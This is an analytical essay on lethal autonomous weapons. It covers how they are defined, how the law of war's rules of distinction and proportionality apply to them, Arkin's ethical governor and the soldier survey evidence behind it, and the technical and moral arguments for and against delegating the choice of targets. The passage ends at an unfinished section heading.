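# Arguments for and against lethal autonomous weapons: predictions about AI and the morality of delegated killing

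## Autonomous weapons and the two questions in dispute

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. One designed to kill is a lethal autonomous weapon, which opponents call a killer robot. Armies have used simple versions, such as landmines, for generations, and navies have relied for decades on automatic guns against incoming missiles. Public controversy grew sharply in 2012, when Human Rights Watch, an organisation that campaigns against abuses in war, published a critical report called *Losing Humanity* and the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on the subject. Diplomats in Geneva have since discussed these weapons for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an international instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

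People disagree about two questions in this debate, and they often argue about one while believing they are arguing about the other. The first is whether machines will come to comply with the law of war better than human soldiers do. The second is whether it is morally permissible to give a machine the decision to kill, however well it performs.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most people start from the US Department of Defense's definition, which covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many academic critics use something close to it. A weapon still counts if an operator watches over it and can stop it.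 The department calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it attacks only targets that a person has already selected (Horowitz 2016, *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*). The definition quoted here dates from January 2023. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*).

The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepted the American test and added a second. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that the weapon must also be complex enough that "even when it is functioning perfectly, there remains some uncertainty" about what it will attack and why. Observers struggle to explain such a weapon's behaviour without talking as if it had reasons. They might say that it took the truck for a rocket launcher, or the farmer for a sniper. His model case is a weapon that owes much of its behaviour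 to machine learning.

This extra condition picks out the weapons that trouble people, but it also builds the critics' chief worry into the meaning of the word. Lundgren and Wood want a definition to leave later arguments open, and they object to any that makes serious unpredictability part of the concept. The law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, so a definition with enough unpredictability would settle the debate over a ban in advance. Their main target is a more elaborate definition than Sparrow's, and their objection applies less strongly to his because it requires only "some uncertainty".

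Governments have skewed definitions the other way, by making them too narrow. In 2017 the British defence ministry called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let the ministry say it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since loosened the wording.

The newest definition comes from an expert group of governments that meets under the United Nations. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's account in the record of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening, whatever their designers intended. In a United Nations transcript of the group's closing session, the chair also explained that a weapon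 counts if its users specify only a class of targets and let it select the individual ones. Lundgren and Wood consider even this definition far too broad, because a missile interceptor can also kill people if its debris falls on a town. They would reserve "lethal" for weapons designed to kill.

### From the landmine to the moral agent

Autonomy comes in degrees, and five examples mark out the range.

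The landmine, the crudest of these weapons, explodes when something presses on its sensor. The American definition alone would cover it, but the directive that contains the definition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes mines by name. Sparrow's second condition excludes them more neatly, because the reason a mine went off is clear even though nobody knows in advance who will step on it.

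The Phalanx is a gun that defends warships against missiles and aircraft. Normally, Horowitz writes, an operator identifies each threat and fires. When too many arrive at once, the operator switches on an automatic mode in which the computer does the targeting, and can stop it with an override switch. Specialists speak of a human "in the loop" who must act before the weapon fires, "on the loop" who can intervene, or "out of the loop". *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, puts the Phalanx in the last group despite the switch, because no sailor can follow events at the gun's speed. American policy requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts defences like the Phalanx if they are supervised, protect bases or crewed ships from sudden attack, and fire only at objects.

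A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Israel's Harpy looks for one type of radar and destroys it.

Horowitz imagined a Reaper, the American armed drone, with software that let it search for particular people or groups and fire on them by itself. In 2016 he thought no military was planning to build one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that by November 2026 activists were saying that drones able to strike on their own had already been used in combat in select cases, but not widely.

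The last example is an imaginary machine with full moral agency, able to weigh reasons, choose freely and bear responsibility for what it does. *Warfare* calls this a fourth kind of loop and adds that no such machine exists.

Which arguments people find convincing depends a good deal on which of these weapons they have in mind. Autonomy seems to raise no new question in the case of the landmine, because whoever laid it is responsible for it. Delegation seems sensible for the Phalanx, since the missile arrives faster than a sailor can react and the gun's targets are not people. The Harpy raises concern about bystanders. Horowitz notes that it will hit a radar on the roof of a school as readily as one on a military base. Its behaviour is still predictable, though, and the person who launched it is easy to identify.

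The serious objections all apply to the drone. It has to tell fighters from villagers, its operators may not foresee what it will do, and its target is a human being. The strongest argument in its favour also applies, since soldiers who hunt an enemy among civilians do some of their worst killing out of fear, anger and exhaustion, which a drone does not feel. If a machine were a moral agent and could answer for a crime, the objection that nobody answers for it would fail.

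Horowitz concluded that a single verdict on "autonomous weapons" is unlikely to be right. He found the ethical problems modest for munitions, larger for ships and aircraft that fire by themselves, and largest for planning systems that would direct whole operations. Lundgren and Wood also consider the kind of target. A weapon built to destroy tanks will often kill the crew, but tanks have distinctive features, and recognising one is usually easier than establishing that a person is a combatant.

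### One attack on a village compound

The law of war sets the same test for every attack, whether a person or a machine selects the target. Its main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though it accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality as binding.

In a hypothetical case, an aircraft is flying over a walled compound at the edge of a village. That morning, a mortar fired from the yard killed two soldiers at a nearby base. Four men are there now, two of them carrying something long over the shoulder, and smoke is rising from a kitchen.

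Distinction is the rule that attackers may target only combatants and military objects, never civilians. The attacker must first judge whether the four men are carrying rifles or lengths of pipe. Even if they are carrying rifles, they may not be fighters, since Sparrow points out that men in many places carry weapons as a matter of honour. They may be the mortar team, or they may be the owners of the house, who have returned now that the team has gone. The attacker must also judge whether the house is a military object. It becomes one when fighters use it, but they may have stopped using it an hour ago.

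Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To judge the harm, the attacker has to estimate how many people are in the kitchen and the back rooms, where no camera reaches, and what the blast will do next door. The military advantage depends on whether the mortar will fire again tonight, whether the base still matters or the army is leaving it next week, and how the enemy will respond. The attacker must then compare these two guesses, which have no common unit.

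The rule of precautions requires an attacker to take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. The attacker must consider whether a patrol could arrest the men instead, whether a smaller warhead would be enough, and whether the mortar team would still be there if the strike waited until the family went out. A warning might give the children time to escape, or it might only let the team move the mortar. The duty continues after the order is given, so if a child walks into the yard, the attacker must call off the strike if that is still possible.

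Someone who is out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture is hors de combat, and nobody may attack him. One man in the yard raises his arms, but he may be surrendering or waving to a neighbour. Another has lain still beside the wall since an exchange of fire at noon. Sparrow observes that an unconscious soldier can look very like one lying in ambush, and may never have had the chance to surrender. Sparrow adds that an attack can be wrong because it is needlessly destructive, even when no civilians are nearby. The attacker must therefore consider whether something less than flattening the compound would be enough.

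Only one of these questions, whether something is a rifle or a pipe, is mainly about recognising an object. The others require some knowledge of local custom, people's intentions and the course of the campaign. A commander can settle some of them before launch by choosing the place and time, which leaves less for the machine to get right. Those judgements become less reliable the longer the machine searches on its own.

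Fewer of these problems arise when the attack is on the open sea. Submarines carry few civilians, so distinction and proportionality are far easier to satisfy. Recognizing a disabled enemy is still a problem, because a warship that has lost all its guns may look much like one that is ready to fire on radar. The Red Cross proposed a similar legal boundary in a working paper of August 2026. ICRC (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit the rest to "military objectives by nature", meaning things like tanks that are military in themselves. An autonomous weapon would not be allowed to attack a village house that fighters happen to be using, though a human attacker might lawfully strike it.

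### A prediction and a moral question

Suppose someone tested drones and soldiers on a thousand such compounds, and the drones made fewer unlawful attacks. That would be evidence for the performance claim, the prediction that machines will come to obey the law of war better than human soldiers do, but only for compounds of that sort and in comparison with soldiers of that standard. Would it also show that commanders may send the drones?

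The answer depends on what makes an act wrong. A consequentialist judges acts only by their results, which here mainly means how many people die wrongly. For a strict consequentialist, the two questions are nearly the same, because commanders should use machines if they kill fewer innocents and nothing else gets worse. But a weapon that saves civilians in each battle could still lead to more deaths overall if it made governments readier to go to war. A deontologist holds that some acts are wrong even when they produce the better result. On this view, a commander must not shoot ten prisoners, even if doing so would end a siege early and save hundreds. If letting a machine select a human being for death is also an act of this kind, a better result across the thousand compounds does not make it permissible.

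Objections to autonomous weapons therefore fall into two kinds. A contingent objection, such as "It cannot tell a rifle from a pipe", would no longer apply if machines became good enough. Sparrow's claim that killing by machine disrespects the person killed is an in-principle objection, which would remain however well machines performed. An in-principle objection may supply only a pro tanto reason, one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh, so a person can think delegation wrong in itself and still accept it when the alternative is a massacre.

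Some objections do not fit neatly into either category. Critics fear a responsibility gap, in which wrongful harm is done through a machine and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Better machines would make such harms rarer, but it would still be unclear whom to blame for those that remained. In that respect, the objection is one of principle. Yet a legislature might close the gap, at least in law, by making commanders liable, and it could do so whether or not the machines improved.

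Two questions with two answers each give four positions.

Human Rights Watch answers no to both questions. Sparrow lists it among the critics who stress how far robots are from outperforming soldiers, and it also campaigns for a ban on moral grounds. The Red Cross's demands address both questions too. It wants a prohibition on unpredictable weapons, which better engineering might satisfy, and another on weapons that target people directly, which as worded would apply even to a flawless machine.

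Sparrow thinks machines might prove more reliable than people against ships, tanks and aircraft within a set area, but he still answers no to the moral question and wants a treaty to ban them. He also answers no to the moral question for infantry combat in towns, where he expects machines to fail for the foreseeable future. These differing predictions are a good reason to ask how machines will perform in each kind of battle separately.

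The third pair of answers combines doubt about the machines with no objection to delegation as such, and it can lead to opposite policies. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons because they were not yet reliable enough. Others would delegate without waiting for machines to judge better, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted aircraft, a submarine must keep silent to survive, and an air battle may be decided in seconds. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The argument from speed is uncomfortable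 because it would apply equally if the machines were somewhat worse than soldiers at sparing civilians.

The remaining position answers yes to both questions. Russia's delegation came close to it in Geneva in September 2026. According to the United Nations record, the delegation saw "big advantages" in such weapons under international humanitarian law and no convincing case for new prohibitions, though it also called human control important. Russia is a major arms producer, so it has an obvious interest in arguing this. The roboticist Ronald Arkin doesn't represent a government, though he has worked on developing these weapons. He expects machines without fear or anger to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and he thinks that if they do, armies should use them.

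## The case that machines will decide better than soldiers

Arkin designs robots at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army Research Office paid for part of this work. His argument starts from how badly people behave in battle, and he wrote that nothing in his career had been more depressing than studying soldiers (Arkin, 2015). In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that no machine is likely to be perfectly ethical in war, but that machines can be more ethical than the people who fight now.

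The argument has four steps.

1. Wars will continue, and soldiers will often break the law of war when they fight them, even after training.
2. Engineers can eventually build machines that break it less often, at least in some kinds of battle.
3. Armies that used these machines would kill fewer civilians and wreck less civilian property.
4. It would therefore be permissible to use the machines, and perhaps obligatory.

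The first two steps make up the performance claim. The third fails if the machines also make wars more common, an objection that Arkin lists and believes he can answer. Only the fourth step answers the moral question.

Arkin wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* around 2013 that there "may even exist a moral imperative" to use machines if they come to outperform soldiers. He points out that Human Rights Watch once described precision-guided bombs as a moral imperative for armies fighting in cities, and he finds it contradictory that it wants to ban autonomous weapons before anyone knows whether they would protect civilians. The comparison is only partly fair, because a guided bomb goes where a person has sent it. It is consistent to demand accurate bombs and also insist that people choose the targets.

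### Six reasons to expect better machines

Arkin gave six reasons for the second step in 2010 and repeated them, almost unchanged, in a collection from the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2017).

The most persuasive argument is that a robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speed up has a second or two to decide, and may die if he waits. A commander can order a robot to move closer, let the driver shoot first and accept the loss of the machine. Robots will also carry sensors better than human eyes and ears, including radar that sees through walls, which might show how many people are inside a village compound. Before firing, they can combine reports from many sources faster than a person could.

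Arkin also argues that fear and anger push soldiers towards crimes, and that engineers can build machines without these emotions. People under stress also tend to fit new information to their existing beliefs and ignore whatever contradicts them. Arkin calls this "scenario fulfilment", and it may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks engineers can build machines without this weakness too. Finally, he argues that a robot serving beside soldiers could record and report crimes by any side, and that soldiers who knew this might commit fewer.

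Some of these advantages do not require autonomy. A Reaper pilot sits thousands of miles from the target and can also wait safely. A human commander can view images from a wall-penetrating radar, and an unarmed robot can report crimes. Autonomy adds speed and removes frightened or angry people from the choice of target. Arkin points out that abuses occur even when a human controls a drone, and he worries that distance makes killing feel unreal. But he also welcomes another remedy, software that would advise soldiers on the ethics of an attack and leave the decision to them.

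Emotion can also keep soldiers from killing. Arkin cites army interviews from the Second World War in which only 15% of the men had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance to. Historians dispute the figure, and Arkin uses it to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. But if it is roughly right, reluctance to kill has spared many people, and a machine without fear would also lack that reluctance.

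### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence that soldiers break the law comes from a US Army survey. Between August and October 2006, mental-health researchers questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, as Harben reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). It was the fourth such survey of the war and the first with questions about battlefield ethics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

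About 10% of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants, defined as damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it was not necessary. The other answers that Arkin stresses are about attitudes. The campaign group Human Rights First and the Los Angeles Times also published several of these answers separately for each service.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
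| Agreed that all noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |

These answers are disturbing, but they don't show how many unlawful killings took place, because killing was not among the types of misconduct the survey covered. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) lists those types. Soldiers could report insulting civilians, damaging property or striking people needlessly, or that their unit changed or ignored the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may fire.

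Soldiers probably underreported even these lesser offences, because some will have feared punishment despite the promise of anonymity. To encourage honesty, the researchers asked mild questions and let each soldier judge what had been "necessary".

The attitudes are harder to interpret. A soldier who says he would treat every noncombatant as an insurgent may be angry about a friend's death and never harm anyone. Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, made a similar point about the answers on torture, saying that these men and women had been seeing their friends injured. Soldiers' reluctance to report comrades also suggests that official records of civilian deaths are incomplete. An official subcommittee quoted in Time reached the same view, though it relied partly on this survey. The percentage of soldiers who would report a comrade for harming an innocent person is itself uncertain.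 Arkin's figure implies 55%, but Warner and colleagues give 44% for the same survey.

Jelinek (2007) reported in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, an Associated Press article, that officials had also picked the units that had seen the most combat, so the percentages are probably too high for the force as a whole. This barely weakens Arkin's case, since troops in heavy combat are the ones he thinks machines could improve on. His explanation also fits the data. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as calmer ones, and when Warner and colleagues studied a brigade in Iraq a year later, the amount of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else they measured.

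The same study also challenges Arkin's first step, which assumes that training will not solve the problem. He has written of his "pessimism in reforming human behavior". In the winter of 2007–08, officers in the brigade led their troops through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion about scenes from war films. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before this training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 42% to 64%. The study had no control group, and some soldiers may simply have learned which answers their officers wanted. But if an hour or so of discussion can produce even half that improvement, machines will have to do better than soldiers who behave better than those of 2006 did. Human Rights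 First blamed some of the soldiers' attitudes on the US government's equivocation about torture, and people can change that too.

Arkin does cite some evidence about killing, from a study of the Vietnam War. It found that every man in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures combine witnesses with killers, so they don't show how many men killed noncombatants.

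Arkin also borrows a list of reasons why people kill civilians from Hugo Slim's book *Killing Civilians*, including revenge, looting, recklessness, genocide, collective punishment and strategic advantage. He observes that machines don't think this way. That is reassuring if the worry is a soldier on patrol who wants revenge, but it doesn't help when a government has decided to punish a population. The government would control the machines' programming, and their lack of hatred would not stop them from carrying out the policy.

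### The ethical governor

Arkin has also tried to show how engineers could make a weapon obey the law. He and his colleagues built a prototype of an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack a robot proposes and blocks any that would be unlawful. They named it after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and works through five stages.

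1. It gathers evidence. Sensors and intelligence reports supply a label for the target, such as "combatant", and a measure of how certain the label is. The governor turns this information into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. If the certainty falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can try to get a better look.
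2. It checks the prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and apply on every mission, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for the mission at hand. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks the obligations. A lawful attack still needs a positive instruction, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If no instruction applies, the robot holds its fire.
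4. It estimates collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, the governor searches the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any position that would break a prohibition and looks for the one that would do the least harm to people and buildings. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon will do, it blocks the attack.
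5. If the attack has passed every check, it gives permission to fire.

In symbols, the robot may fire only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition forbids the attack, at least one obligation applies, and D ≤ L(n). λ is the certainty about the target, τ is the threshold, and D is the expected harm from the best weapon and position. L(n) is the most harm allowed for a target of military importance n, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team invented limits for the prototype's demonstration, allowing no collateral damage for a target at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5.

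In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property.

In the second, harder test, the aircraft had four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs when it found an enemy convoy in a zone where it had authority to attack. There was a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment block to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The aircraft had identified the convoy with confidence, so the governor checked the rules. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy, and one instructed the aircraft to engage enemy convoys.

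The remaining check was for collateral damage. In the team's made-up figures, a bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and a Hellfire only 20%, but the bomb could damage buildings up to 500 feet away. Dropping it from some positions would have damaged the hospital, which the law forbids, and dropping it from others would have damaged the apartment block, which the convoy was not important enough to justify. The governor eventually found a position that spared both buildings and permitted the strike, although the people in the taxi might still have died.

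The law of war permits some civilian deaths, so even a governor that worked perfectly would let a weapon kill bystanders. People also keep a large part of the decision. Before the governor does its arithmetic, someone has to draw the permitted zone, rate the importance of the target and decide how much harm each rating can justify. These were among the hardest parts of the proportionality judgement in the village compound.

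The governor also depends on the robot identifying its targets correctly. The team assumed that better sensors and software would one day make this possible in the confusion of battle, but critics reject that assumption. If the sensors wrongly labelled the man with raised arms as a combatant with enough certainty, the governor could approve an unlawful attack. Arkin himself describes the work as "baby-steps" and says it is not ready for the field. The tests show that software can apply rules to facts that are already settled, which is a much smaller achievement than judging the compound.

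### Narrow missions, and not yet

Arkin thinks such machines can outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily". He thinks they have the best chance in what he calls bounded morality, meaning narrow missions with situations that engineers can plan for, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone. At least for now, he would use them in intense wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians, and not in villages. They would fight alongside soldiers, who could override them. In 2017 he estimated that this kind of ethical software was "a decade or two away" from battlefield use. The problems he lists as unsolved include telling combatants from noncombatants and recognising people who are hors de combat. In the meantime he supports a moratorium, and he would accept a ban if machines proved unable to reduce civilian deaths.

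These limits make Arkin's prediction more believable, but they also reduce the good the machines could do. The survey he relies on describes troops fighting insurgents among civilians in Iraq, yet he would not use the machines in counterinsurgency. Where there are fewer civilians, soldiers have fewer opportunities to mistreat them, so replacing soldiers with machines would save fewer lives. The survey therefore gives little idea of how much a machine would improve on a soldier in the battles Arkin has in mind.

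Restricting where autonomous weapons fight also makes them easier to defend in law. Critics often object that these weapons cannot reliably tell legitimate targets from protected people. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that these critics have misunderstood the principle. The basic rule in Additional Protocol I, which Wood quotes, places the duty of distinction on the parties to a conflict, which in practice means the people who plan and order attacks. A commander could fulfil that duty with a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, as long as there are no farmers in the area where it is used. This defence does not depend on machines judging better than soldiers, but it does not help in places where civilians are present, such as a village.

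### From permission to duty

Several writers go further than Arkin's "may" and argue that governments have a duty to use these weapons. One argument starts from what commanders owe their own troops. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed the principle of unnecessary risk. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. An army that owns a bomb-disposal robot, for example, should not send a soldier to do the job by hand.

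Strawser used the principle to argue for remotely piloted aircraft, but it is harder to apply to autonomous ones. A remote pilot is already out of danger, so autonomy makes soldiers safer only where remote control is impossible or leaves some of them in danger. The condition about justice also means the principle cannot be used against someone who thinks delegating killing is itself unjust. Strawser believes a parallel argument supports autonomous weapons, though he has also helped develop one of the in-principle objections to them.

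*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) widens the principle to cover remote pilots. It argues that a state must also protect its soldiers from unnecessary moral and psychological risk, which a pilot can face without being in physical danger. It concludes that states are obliged to deploy sophisticated autonomous weapons, because no other feasible policy would reduce all these risks as much. Where the technology does not exist yet, states have strong reasons to spend time and money developing it. The essay's claim about other policies needs more support. If Warner and colleagues are right, training already reduces one moral risk, that a soldier will do something shameful.

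A duty to one's own soldiers also doesn't cover harm to other people. A machine might spare its operators trauma but kill more villagers. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) focus on how the weapons distribute risk. They note that earlier defenders of these weapons had argued from consequences, but they argue from just war theory, the traditional account of when and how people may fight. On their view, armies may use the weapons if doing so redistributes risk fairly, and a lower total of deaths would not be enough by itself. They think some weapons will meet that test.

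Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) go furthest. In *The Future of War*, they argue that if engineers can build machines that tell combatants from noncombatants, and can program moral values into them, human soldiers should leave the battlefield to those machines. They set two conditions. States must agree on the moral programming, and the machines' judgement must be at least as good as a person's. Umbrello and his co-authors think the law of war and the rules of engagement are enough for the first condition, and they would prohibit any autonomous weapon that failed either one.

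Part of their case repeats Arkin's points about emotion and fatigue. The rest comes from Joseph Nadeau, who argued that only androids can be ethical. In his view, an agent is responsible only if it acts freely, and an action is free only if the agent has reasons for it beforehand. He claimed that people rarely have such reasons and often invent them afterwards, while a robot built on a theorem prover or a neural network always acts on prior reasons.

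This argument is weak, because evidence that people sometimes invent reasons afterwards does not show that they hardly ever act on reasons. The state of a program causes what the robot does next, but a thermostat's behaviour has prior causes too, and nobody thinks it acts for reasons in the sense that responsibility requires. If soldiers did not act freely, it would also be unjust to convict them of war crimes. Umbrello and colleagues do not need the argument anyway, since they define an ethical weapon as one that follows the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a disciplined soldier can follow both. They also hope that autonomous weapons could replace nuclear ones as a deterrent, but the swarms in their example would "poison your streams, set fire to your farms", which machines that obey the law of war would not do.

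In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues more modestly that leaders who delegate killing to machines risk abandoning their responsibility, but may also be at fault if they refuse AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm or protect their own troops. Filler still wants people to decide when to use force and to answer for it. His argument therefore supports a weapon that chooses targets alone no more strongly than it supports software that helps a commander choose them.

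The military strategist T. X. Hammes is mainly concerned with winning. In *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, a 2023 essay for the Atlantic Council, he calls it "morally imperative" for democracies to develop, field and, if necessary, use these weapons. His evidence comes from Ukraine, which had ordered 200,000 drones for delivery that year and trained 10,000 pilots. Both sides were jamming the radio links that remotely piloted drones need. He also argues that autonomy is the only practical way to fly thousands of drones at once. He finds it hard to imagine a more unethical decision than sending citizens to war without the weapons to win.

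Hammes notes that tired, angry or prejudiced people have often pulled the trigger, and that a mine that tries to tell combatants from noncombatants is less likely to hurt the wrong person than one that doesn't. But the mine example compares two machines and shows nothing about soldiers. Like the argument from speed, his main argument does not depend on machines sparing more civilians, and a Russian general could make the same argument to his own government. It supports a duty only for a country that has a just cause and cannot win without the weapons.

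Hammes also makes an exception for hunting individual militants with drones. American crews had days or weeks to study a target, and senior officers usually consulted lawyers before deciding. Hammes thinks it was right to refuse autonomous weapons for that work, and will still be right wherever those conditions hold.

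## The case that machines cannot be trusted to choose targets

Hammes would not use autonomous weapons for one kind of task, the patient hunt for a single militant. Other writers think machines would choose targets badly in most of the places where armies now fight. Their objection is contingent, so its strength depends on exactly what they think machines cannot do, and why.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey made the technical case in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that robots lack three things they would need to tell combatants from civilians: adequate sensors, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, and the common sense to understand what is happening on a battlefield. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), and Sparrow developed the second and third points. In 2009 the three men and Jürgen Altmann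 founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for talks about a ban, and Sharkey later provided a technical review of Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for their claims, which have to be judged on the merits of the arguments.

### Rifles, fighters and the wounded

The easiest task is to tell a rifle from something that looks like one, such as a metal tube or a folded umbrella (Sparrow's examples). The software has to do this from any angle, in bad light and among clutter, while the aircraft carrying the camera is moving. It also has to find and track people who carry nothing, including children, because an attacker must estimate how many civilians would die.

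Hammes's discriminating landmine would have a more basic problem with seeing its targets. In *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (2015), the ethicist Wendell Wallach responded to a similar proposal by pointing out that most mines are buried, so dirt would probably cover the camera.

Sharkey thought in 2012 that a robot's sensors could tell that something was a human being, but not much else. He guessed that limited visual discrimination might be possible in narrow circumstances within fifty years. That forecast was too pessimistic. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes image-recognition models that armies can use to identify soldiers, weapons and tanks in live video. Better AI has already solved much of this first problem, although no software can recognise what its sensors fail to detect.

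It is harder to establish that a man with a rifle is a fighter, because the image may not contain the answer. Where men carry guns by custom, a farmer and an insurgent can look the same. Sparrow adds that old tanks sometimes stand in playgrounds for children to climb on, and that peacekeepers or neutral troops may be close to the enemy. A sharper camera would not solve this problem, because two identical images can require opposite decisions.

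Nor does the law supply a definition to program. Sharkey notes that the 1949 Geneva Conventions rely on common sense, and that Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Asaro makes the same point with the Red Cross's guidance on civilians who join the fighting, and who lose their protection while they take a direct part in it. The guidance sets three conditions:

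1. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
2. The act, or a coordinated operation of which it is an essential part, must cause that harm directly, in one causal step.
3. The person must intend the act to support one side in the conflict and to damage the other.

A farmer who shoots at soldiers to stop them murdering his family does not meet the third condition, though a drone overhead might record exactly the same thing if he were an insurgent. Asaro concludes that applying distinction requires an understanding of people's purposes, of who has authority over whom, and of what an act will lead to, and that distinction is therefore not a rule for sorting each person into one of two categories.

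In another example, from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can see that she is afraid and the children are playing, while a machine might register one person running towards it and two more with weapons. The organisation argues that a machine without emotions cannot work out what others feel by consulting its own feelings. This is probably true, but there are other ways to work it out. Someone who isn't afraid of spiders can learn to predict how people who are will react by watching a few of them, and software might learn what frightened parents look and sound like in the same way. The example shows that the machine needs to understand the scene, but not that it needs emotions to do so.

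The third task is to recognise someone who is hors de combat. Surrender is easier to recognise than incapacity. Engineers could train software to recognise a white flag, or governments could agree that soldiers will carry a beacon and switch it on when they give up. But an unconscious man can't do either. Human Rights Watch imagines a robot sentry that has just shot an intruder. He may be winded, pretending, slightly hurt but easy to capture, or too badly wounded to be a threat, and the sentry has to determine which of these is true before it fires again.

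Sparrow thinks people can often recognise such cases from context and from what they expect others to do. He doubts that a machine could do so without human-level general intelligence. But part of the difficulty is a lack of information, which intelligence cannot make up for. If a dying man looks the same from the air as one lying in ambush, the pilot of a remotely controlled drone cannot tell them apart either. A patrol on the ground could walk up to the man and take him prisoner, which is a reason to prefer patrols to aircraft of any kind.

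### Weighing the deaths of civilians

Sharkey divides the proportionality problem into an easy part and a hard one. The easy part is choosing the weapon and aim point that will do the least damage, once someone has decided to attack. American forces already had software for this, called "bugsplat". Sharkey writes that if 200 children were in a school near the target, such software might reduce the number killed from 200 to 50. The hard part is deciding whether to attack at all when 50 children will die.

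Arkin's ethical governor handles the easy part by searching for the release position that does the least harm. For the hard part, it relies on a table of limits that people have filled in beforehand. Sparrow's list of factors in the decision suggests how much that table leaves out. Besides the questions that arose at the village compound, the attacker has to consider how likely another chance to strike is. Sharkey also asks whether a successful strike might set back the campaign by turning the local population against it.

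In an example from Human Rights Watch, an autonomous aircraft has correctly identified an enemy leader in a city. Cars are passing and a school bus may turn into the street, so the expected harm changes from second to second. The military value of killing the leader also changes, though more slowly. It may be high during an offensive and very low once his deputies have taken over.

Better AI would help with much of this, since a machine might estimate blast damage, traffic and even the enemy's next move more accurately than a tired staff officer could. But no one can predict how many civilian deaths would be "excessive", because that depends on how much weight the attacker ought to give to civilian lives relative to military gain. The usual legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available, and reasonable commanders disagree. This makes the performance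 claim hard even to state for proportionality. Counting a machine's errors of proportion, unlike counting how often it mistakes a pipe for a rifle, would require people to agree first on the right answers.

### What the ethical governor leaves out

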